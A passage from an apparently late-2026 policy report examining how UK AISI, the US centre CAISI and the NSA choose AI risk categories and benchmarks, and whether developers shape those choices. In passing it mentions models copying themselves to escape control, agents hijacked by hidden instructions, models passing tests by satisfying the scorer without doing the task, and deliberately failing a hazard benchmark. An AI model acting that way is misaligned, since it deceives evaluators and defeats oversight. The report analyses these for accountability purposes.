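UK AISI presented its work on societal impacts at the summit in November 2023. The closest developer test came a month later, when Anthropic published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), which varied people's age, sex and race in decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Both resemble much older experiments in which economists sent employers matching job applications under different names. Of the three tests, the one on careers is the most likely to have come before a developer's equivalent, but it belongs to the subject the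 institute later dropped.

### How the list compares with the companies' lists

Three leading developers publish policies that list the risks they test for and specify the point at which they will add safeguards. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The table gives the date each risk first appeared in these policies and in the British documents. It covers versions of the policies up to the end of 2025, and British documents starting with the government's discussion paper of October 2023.

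| Risk | UK government or UK AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | October 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Cyber attacks | October 2023 | September 2023, without a threshold of its own | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Autonomous action, including self-copying or AI research | October 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
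| Persuasion or manipulation | October 2023 | Not a category | December 2023 to April 2025 | From September 2025 |
| Social bias | October 2023, gone from UK AISI's list by May 2025 | Not a category | Not a category | Not a category |
| Ordinary crime | Autumn 2024, in UK AISI's own work | Not a category | Not a category | Not a category |
| Overreliance, job losses and unstable markets | October 2023 for job losses, all three on UK AISI's agenda in May 2025 | Not a category | Not a category | Not a category |

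The lists agree on weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy. Anthropic published its policy about a month before the British discussion paper, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs afterwards. A month's lead is weak evidence of influence, particularly for biological weapons and hacking, which worried governments long before these companies existed. A model copying itself to escape its owners' control is a more unusual concern for a government, so it is the item officials are most likely to have taken from people who build or study AI.

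Persuasion is more informative, because the companies' lists and the British one diverged. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. The next month UK AISI made human influence one of its six areas, and it later ran large studies of how much chatbots could change people's political views. If it had copied OpenAI's list, it would have dropped the subject. Crime and job losses also point to independence, because no company's policy treats them as dangers that trigger its safeguards, although the companies do study some of these subjects in other ways.

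Developers have more influence over the thresholds. In the *Trends Report*, UK AISI says it assesses chemical and biological capabilities partly "relative to labs' own risk thresholds". Using a company's thresholds is practical because the company is most likely to act when its own policy requires it to. But if the company set them too high, a sound government test could still give a reassuring result. In 2024 the institute had aimed to define in advance which test results would cross its own thresholds.

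The institute also depends on developers for much of the evidence on its newest priority, AI systems that do AI research. Inc. Russia reports that the November 2026 letter from de Zoete and Burnikell cites Anthropic's figure that Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February. They also write that the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents doing the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day. Inc. Russia notes that much of the letter's data comes from the developers' internal estimates.

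Cooperation explains this dependence better than capture does, because only the companies can see how much of their research their models do. UK AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on making automated research more transparent. It has said it does not want to impose requirements on developers and will work out the practices with them, so the companies will also help decide how much of this research outsiders can see.

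## How does the US centre choose its benchmarks, and who made them?

The British institute explains its choice of benchmarks in documents about its methods. The best evidence of how CAISI chooses is in its reports on individual models. These list the tests, and the recent ones also name the people who made them.

The centre first tested American models, while it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it and the British institute published joint tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development. The US team relied heavily on public academic tests. For cyber attacks it used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that researchers at Stanford University, rather than either developer, had collected from past competitions.

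Since CAISI took its current name in June 2025, the main evaluations it has published have been of Chinese models. The government chose this focus. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST a list of tasks, including studying frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publishing the results "as appropriate". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) repeats the list.

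### What reasons the reports give

In September 2025, CAISI published a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the work as a response to the Action Plan, which also told CAISI to assess foreign models' capabilities, adoption, security flaws and political influence. The findings follow that list closely and add cost, so the government's aims explain the choice of topics well.

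NIST says little about why individual tests were chosen, describing them only as leading public benchmarks, plus private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* names many of the public ones. They include SWE-bench Verified and Breakpoint for software, MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge, three sets of problems from student mathematics contests, and AgentDojo for resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions turn an AI agent against its user. CAISI wrote its own test of censorship because no standard one existed.

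Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". His approval doesn't show that anyone chose the tests to produce that result.

Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It ran eight capability benchmarks using the methods from the DeepSeek report, and a larger version of the censorship test. CAISI did not separately explain why it chose the eight, but reusing them allowed a direct comparison with DeepSeek's models.

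Some of these tests no longer distinguished the models well. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, all seven models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored between 85.5% and 90.2%. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking 40%. The size of the gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on which benchmark a report uses.

In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains. It dropped four of the earlier eight, including Cybench and MMLU-Pro, and added several harder tests. It highlighted two held-out benchmarks: the semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, a software test that CAISI built itself.

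CAISI had a good reason to want private tests, because in late 2025 it had found that models sometimes passed its public benchmarks by looking up answers online or by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task properly. However, it kept SWE-bench Verified even though it had found the same problem there.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers a model from another Chinese developer. CAISI again reported nine capability benchmarks, but it replaced ARC-AGI-2 with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It did not explain the change. The report also covers hijacking, cyber misuse and sensitive biology questions. Z.ai had published no results on these subjects, so CAISI was not taking its list of subjects from the developer it was testing.

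UK AISI and CAISI gave a more practical reason later that month in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 but had not yet published its weights, the files the institutes needed to run it on their own machines. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a few cyber tests, including ExploitBench and the British cyber range "The Last Ones", which Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts.

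With so little data, CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so it reported a wider margin of error. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that test and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of about 21% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The difference between GLM-5.2's two scores is small, but it suggests that changes in how an office runs a test can affect a score even when the questions stay the same.

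### Who made the tests

The table covers the main capability benchmarks in these reports. "First" means before CAISI or its predecessor published a score of its own.

| Benchmark | Maker | AI developer's part | Models CAISI used it on | Did developers publish scores first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an academic benchmark | Made it | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 | Yes |
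| FrontierScience | OpenAI | Made it | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| MMMLU | OpenAI, from an academic benchmark | Made it | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes |
| GPQA | New York University researchers | One author also worked at Anthropic | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academics led from the University of Waterloo | None that CAISI mentions | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes |
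| Cybench | Stanford researchers | None that CAISI mentions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking | No |
| CVE-Bench | University of Illinois researchers, with private tasks added for CAISI's version | None that CAISI mentions | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking | Unclear |
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon University researchers | None that CAISI mentions | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Unclear |
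| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit | None that CAISI mentions | DeepSeek V4 | Yes |
| Three mathematics sets (SMT, OTIS-AIME, PUMaC) | CAISI, from student contests | None that CAISI mentions | DeepSeek (2025), DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, and two of the three on Kimi K2 Thinking | No, for CAISI's versions |
| CTF-Archive | CAISI, from an Arizona State University training site | None that CAISI mentions | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 | No |
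| PortBench | CAISI | None that CAISI mentions | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 | No |

OpenAI made three of these benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, it had programmers screen a set of real software bugs that academics had published in 2023. In August 2024 it released the 500 they judged fair. CAISI now uses 489 of them, from 12 popular projects.

OpenAI made MMMLU by having translators put MMLU, the academic knowledge test, into 14 languages. It also made FrontierScience, a set of science problems at the level of either international olympiads or doctoral research. CAISI ran only the olympiad part on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, using a version written for Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

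CAISI credits GPQA to researchers from New York University, and most of its authors did work there. But Samuel Bowman, the senior author, also worked at Anthropic, so one frontier developer had a closer connection with the test than CAISI's description suggests. This does not make the questions unfair, since experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote them and other experts checked them.

The benchmarks' funding is harder to trace, because CAISI's reports do not say who paid for the academic ones. OpenAI and CAISI presumably paid for the ones they made.

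OpenAI's tests have a substantial but not dominant influence on CAISI's combined scores. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. If the calculation used only the nine benchmarks in the V4 report, OpenAI's two would carry a fifth of the total weight, and the five that CAISI built would carry half. The actual calculation also includes older benchmarks, so these shares are approximate.

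OpenAI's models also had no obvious advantage on OpenAI's own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On FrontierScience, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. A test could still favour its maker in subtler ways, such as by covering the kinds of work the maker's models do best, but these scores show no sign of that.

### Why keep a test its maker had given up?

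In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. It said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the problems they often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. CAISI included the benchmark in its V4 report about two months later and in its GLM-5.2 report in July.

CAISI gives no reason for this. Its method would have let it stop running the test without losing the old results, as it did with Cybench, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, which it calls "historical benchmarks" and still uses to plot trends. The most natural guess is still that it wanted to compare new models with the many earlier ones it had tested on the benchmark, but it may just have wanted a well-known public test alongside its private one.

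Whatever the centre's reason for keeping the test, the decision is evidence that it wasn't merely following OpenAI or trying to make DeepSeek look bad. If it were merely following OpenAI, it would probably have dropped the test when OpenAI did. The centre also had a good excuse to drop the test, which would have made DeepSeek look worse by leaving PortBench, on which V4 did much worse, as the only software test in the report.

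### How the tests changed the verdict on DeepSeek V4

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old. By CAISI's figures it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of that difference seems to come from the choice of tests.

These are CAISI's scores for V4 and two OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper model than GPT-5.5, and it has no score on ARC-AGI-2.

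| Benchmark | Open to the public? | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly private | 79% | – | 46% |
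| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 92% | 96% |

The contrast is clearest between the two software tests. V4 is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Based on the margins of error in the GLM-5.2 report, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 14 points on SWE-bench Verified and about 22 to 46 on PortBench.

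CAISI makes the same contrast in a two-part chart. One part shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, on which V4 is roughly level with the best American models. The other shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite that DeepSeek did not report, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, on which V4 is well behind. In the caption, CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks for their results.

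That statement only partly answers an obvious objection. The commitment covers the whole suite, while the chart's second part shows only the tests "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind". A reader who saw only the chart would miss the mathematics tests, where V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5. CAISI published all nine scores in a table, so it hid nothing, but the chart makes the contrast look sharper than the full results do.

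CAISI calculates its headline figure of eight months from all the tests together, using item response theory. This method comes from school examinations and estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

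CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time (odds of about 14 to 1).

This method puts results from many tests on one scale, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics set and 32% on hacking challenges, so its overall number depends heavily on how much weight each subject gets. Equal weights are a reasonable choice, but a government that cared mostly about science and mathematics would have found V4 much closer to the frontier.

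### Overfitting or a slanted choice?

One explanation for the gap between the two software tests is that DeepSeek's V4 overfitted to public benchmarks. A model overfits when it becomes good at a known test without becoming equally good at the wider skill. This can happen through contamination, or because a company trains the model heavily on similar exercises. NIST's guidance document NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. If V4 overfitted, its accuracy on the fixed benchmark would be much higher than its accuracy on the larger population.

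Critics of CAISI could attribute the same gap to a slanted choice of tests. CAISI built PortBench, keeps its tasks private and works for a government that wants to show American models ahead. It might have chosen a kind of programming that V4 happened to be bad at.

GPT-5.4 mini is a problem for both explanations because its scores were almost the same as V4's, at 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. If V4's scores are evidence of overfitting, the same evidence applies to this OpenAI model. PortBench also made an American developer look as bad as a Chinese one, which is a problem for the explanation that CAISI designed it to make Chinese developers look bad.

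Other American models also did much worse on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 fell from 79% to 60%. Opus 4.8 scored 6 points above GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points below it on PortBench. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is hard enough to separate the strongest models from the rest, while SWE-bench Verified has become too easy. The mathematics tests support this explanation. CAISI built those too, but V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95%, which left almost no room for a gap.

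ARC-AGI-2 is also evidence against a slant in CAISI's choice of benchmarks, since neither CAISI nor an AI developer made it, and DeepSeek's V4 still trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. The gap in hacking scores also appeared before CAISI had its own hacking test. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 by about 34 points on Stanford's Cybench. The evidence from the newer test, CTF-Archive, is weaker because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated its results on the rest.

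CAISI has also published findings that do not fit a message of American dominance. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare. In July CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and none of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it worked. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had published, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

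The private tests could have a subtler bias. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never received the questions, but it sent the questions to the American models through commercial cloud services. Companies often promise not to train on such data, and there is no evidence that any of them has done so. Still, a test becomes less private after passing through outside systems many times, and any leak would favour the American models. ARC-AGI-2 has a similar limit, since CAISI says some outside parties may have seen its semi-private tasks.

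The fairest way to test for overfitting would be to build a new version of SWE-bench Verified from software bugs reported after V4's training ended. If V4's score fell much more than GPT-5.4 mini's, DeepSeek had probably overfitted. If both scores stayed about the same, the models' low PortBench scores would have more to do with the kind of tasks in PortBench.

To test for a slant, an independent group could write its own version of PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite small command-line tools in another programming language. A similar ranking would suggest that CAISI's version is not slanted. CAISI could help by publishing sample tasks and the date it fixed its list of benchmarks. In May it said it would release a detailed description of PortBench. CAISI would also have to keep the same public list across reports. It changed its tests between its evaluations of V4 and GLM-5.2, so a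 promise about one report does little to limit its choices in the next.

### What NIST advises other evaluators

In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to good practice for automated benchmarks. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems at developers, at firms that use the models or at outside evaluators.

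The draft tells evaluators to decide what they want to find out, then pick a benchmark that fits that aim. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft also asks them to state what a benchmark measures, and whether it does so directly or through a proxy. This concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its name suggests.

CAISI's own software tests show why the advice is useful. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix bugs in well-known projects, and in PortBench it has to translate a tool from one programming language to another. CAISI lists both under "software engineering", but a professional programmer's job also includes working out what a client wants and reviewing colleagues' code. Each test is therefore a proxy for software engineering ability, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other without either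 result being wrong.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that measuring accuracy alone is not enough. It also cites the draft's point that high-stakes risk assessments may need to measure a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. The draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. CAISI's V4 report gives only totals for each benchmark, which makes its results harder to check.

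Developers had a part in the guidance. CAISI says the practices reflect its experience of "partnering with leading U.S. AI organizations" in evaluations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. That is at least as consistent with CAISI drawing on developers' expertise as with regulatory capture, and the comment process makes it hard to tell which happened. CAISI invited comments until 31 March 2026 and did not plan to publish them, but warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. If the final text is softer than the draft, outsiders may not know who asked for the change.

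NIST seems not to have finished the guide by July 2026. That month the international network of testing bodies published its own guide, which still linked to NIST's initial draft (NAAIMES, 2026).

In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that would take some of the choice of tests away from both CAISI and the developers. Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it. Outside organisations supply a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and scores them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* points out that many public leaderboards do not hide their data from developers.

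According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme launches with three tests and results from one model, and NIST aims to expand it to hundreds of datasets and tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* list the subjects of the first tests as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. All three involve analysing images, so they cannot show whether V4 is good at software, and none covers a dangerous ability such as helping to make a weapon.

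If the programme grows, it could supply the kind of evidence that the V4 dispute lacks, because a hospital or a bridge inspector with private data has little reason to favour American or Chinese models. NIST will still influence the selection, since in the early phases it will pick data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects them to have. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply to supply data, and the road map does not exclude AI companies.

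Developers influence this programme mainly by choosing whether to take part. NIST will test submitted models in the order they arrive, but a company that expects a poor score can choose not to submit its model. CAISI's reports on Chinese models do not have that weakness, because CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 and test them without needing permission.

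## Can anyone check a benchmark that is classified?

CAISI doesn't publish the tasks in its private tests, but it does publish the scores and name the tests' makers. For the US government's newest benchmark, outsiders can see neither the scores nor who made it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and put the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, in charge of judging the results.

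### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to build the benchmark and design a framework for using it. The three agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

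A model that scores above some threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define that status any further.

| Step | Who decides | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Receive assessments "as appropriate" |
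| Set the threshold | The same agencies, or the NSA's director (the wording is unclear) | Nothing specified |
| Designate a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | Ask whether a model qualifies |
| Design the voluntary framework | The same three agencies, "with AI developers" | Help design it |
| Give the government access to a model | The developer | Agree or decline |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get early access | The government and the developer together | Help choose |

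The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but the preceding sentence mentions both the threshold and the designation, so it is unclear what the phrase covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director both sets the threshold and designates models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thinks the agencies set the threshold together and the director rules only on individual models. Under either reading, the director is not required to consult NIST, so CAISI has at most an indirect say. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also notes that the role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body.

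Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before public release, but public release would normally come later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order, although UK AISI needs several weeks for its most thorough tests.

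Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer that never asks whether its model qualifies breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers do not take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

On paper, developers help design the framework but have no stated role in building the benchmark. This is some evidence against the capture explanation, since an industry that controlled the process would probably not have left the verdict to the NSA. But the framework affects whether and when the NSA gets a model, so developers could limit the benchmark's use without influencing its tasks.

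The ban on licensing suits developers, but it also suits the president, so it is little evidence of developers' influence. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What the government has released

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

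Officials previewed the framework for the industry the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among those present, and *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Forlini describes the companies as reviewing a "current draft", so they may still have been able to change it. Two of Mitchell's sources said some of the companies felt that officials had given little guidance on how the scheme would work.

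The framework is known to exempt open-weight models, though officials said they might include them later. The exemption is odd on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it. Nvidia is a leading American maker of open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met the president and the Treasury and commerce secretaries the week before. The exemption looks like the result of lobbying, although Mitchell doesn't report what Huang and the officials discussed, and the administration's AI Action Plan had encouraged open models a year earlier.

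Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy itself favours large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. That seems right, but Nvidia and Meta both release open models and both attended, so access to the rules may depend more on a company's size than on the kind of model it makes.

CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked for its release. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so.

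Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the request, which covered the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. Officials blacked out nearly all of the 132 pages in the first release. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions.

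The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it sent an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the index lists:

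- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is the national security exemption, which applies only to classified information. This seems to conflict with the August report that the framework was not classified. The report may have been wrong, or officials may have classified some of the text later.

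The 28 messages show that the scheme was in use and that it started before the framework was finished. The government also says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. If those lists came from the AI companies, as seems likely, the companies influenced who got early access. The index contains no similar evidence about the benchmark.

Even if Protect Democracy wins completely, the benchmark might stay secret, because the narrowed request does not ask for the test tasks or the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify a benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

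### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The usual worry about a public benchmark is that contamination makes scores too high. With this one, a developer might want a low score to avoid designation. If it knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail only those and keep most of its hacking ability. Keeping the tasks private makes both problems less likely, but doesn't require classifying them.

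Classification also protects the benchmark's content. Hickok, who is critical of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A realistic hacking task might contain a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and publishing the task would endanger the software's users.

Even if the benchmark is classified, developers can probably work out the threshold for designation. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks and the NSA tells a company its scores. If a model that solved 17 tasks was not designated and one that solved 23 was, the company knows that the threshold is somewhere from 18 to 23. Scores from a few more models would narrow the range. The public would not have these scores, so in practice the secrecy would mainly keep the threshold from the people the test is meant to protect.

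Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The classified benchmark could easily contain faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose the threshold is 20 tasks and a model solves 21, but the scoring program wrongly rejects three of its solutions. The NSA records 18 and doesn't designate the model. The developer might notice the score is too low but has no reason to complain.

If the mistake goes the other way and a harmless model gets designated, the developer has reason to complain, and the NSA may well find the mistake. Over time, the agency would fix the mistakes that hurt developers and miss the ones that help them, so the benchmark would become more lenient without any lobbying. With a public benchmark, academics and rival companies could look for both kinds of mistake.

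Outsiders also cannot easily detect influence, because they cannot find out who built the tasks, whether a developer had used similar ones first, or whether the threshold moved after a meeting. The NSA has its own interests too. A separate presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, calls for making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. A low threshold would give the government early access to more models, so the agency's interests could distort the test as easily as a developer's.

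UK AISI also keeps details of its methods confidential. In February 2024 it said that people could manipulate the tests if they knew too much about them, which is half of the American case. But the British institute publishes much more. For example, a critic can read its account of "The Last Ones" and object that the simulated network has no defenders. Nobody outside the government and its chosen companies could make an equivalent criticism of the NSA's benchmark.

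### Would the proposed remedies help?

In the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are independently run organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. She names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

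These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts, so they could start fairly quickly. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and Liu argues that they therefore don't depend on developers for money and have no stake in whether a model gets designated. Such an assessor could find the faulty scoring program in the example above, even when the fault helps a developer.

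Their independence from the government is much weaker. The NSA sponsors one of the four, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking its own sponsor's work. Separate funding also doesn't guarantee independence from developers. In 2024, researchers from the Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI jointly published advice on how to test language models' cyber skills. Such collaboration isn't improper, but it is one way a developer's ideas could reach an assessor that takes none of its money.

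The assessors would also need security clearance, so they could see the tasks but not describe them. If they discovered that a developer had talked the NSA into a higher threshold, they could tell the agencies but probably not the public. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Outsiders would learn more from this, because anyone could check whether the criteria fit the existing customers of one or two AI companies.

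Another remedy is to keep the tasks private but publish the method, as CAISI partly does with PortBench. The NSA could say who wrote the tasks, which skills they cover and how it scores them. It could also publish the benchmark's ranking of ten older models, so that researchers could look into any sharp difference from the rankings on "The Last Ones" or ExploitBench. These disclosures would show if a developer had built part of the benchmark and might reveal a slant towards one company's models, but they would not reveal a private conversation about the threshold.

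A digital fingerprint could help outsiders check whether the NSA had moved the threshold after seeing a model's score. Before testing the model, the NSA would put the tasks and the threshold in a file, add some random text to prevent guessing, and publish a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents, but changing even one character in the file produces a different code. If the NSA later released the file, anyone could recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. A new code would also show that the NSA had changed something, and journalists could compare its date with the dates of meetings and product launches, though they still wouldn't know who had asked for the change.

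Releasing old versions of the benchmark would reveal the most about the test itself. Once software makers have fixed the flaws and the NSA has replaced the tasks, there is less reason to keep the old ones secret. Researchers could then look for scoring errors and compare the tasks with developers' own tests. A close match wouldn't prove that developers influenced the benchmark, and the evidence that could settle that question is in emails and minutes.

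Later release also depends on whether officials are willing to publish, and the record so far is poor. Hickok cites June news reports that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI did publish reports on two Chinese models in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

Congress may be more able than any outside tester to find out whether developers influenced the benchmark. But the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and Hickok notes that it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that a bill from Senator Mark Warner would make NSA review compulsory, with penalties. That would stop developers from opting out, but it would not make the test any easier to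 check.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Committees can demand correspondence and question officials in closed session. They could ask the NSA when it set the threshold, whether it ever changed it, and which companies it had spoken to beforehand.

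## How do the EU, Asian institutes and the international network settle on measures?

The EU published successive drafts of its testing rules, so outsiders can compare each one with what companies and campaigners were asking for at the time. This makes the rules far easier to check than the NSA's benchmark.

### What EU law requires

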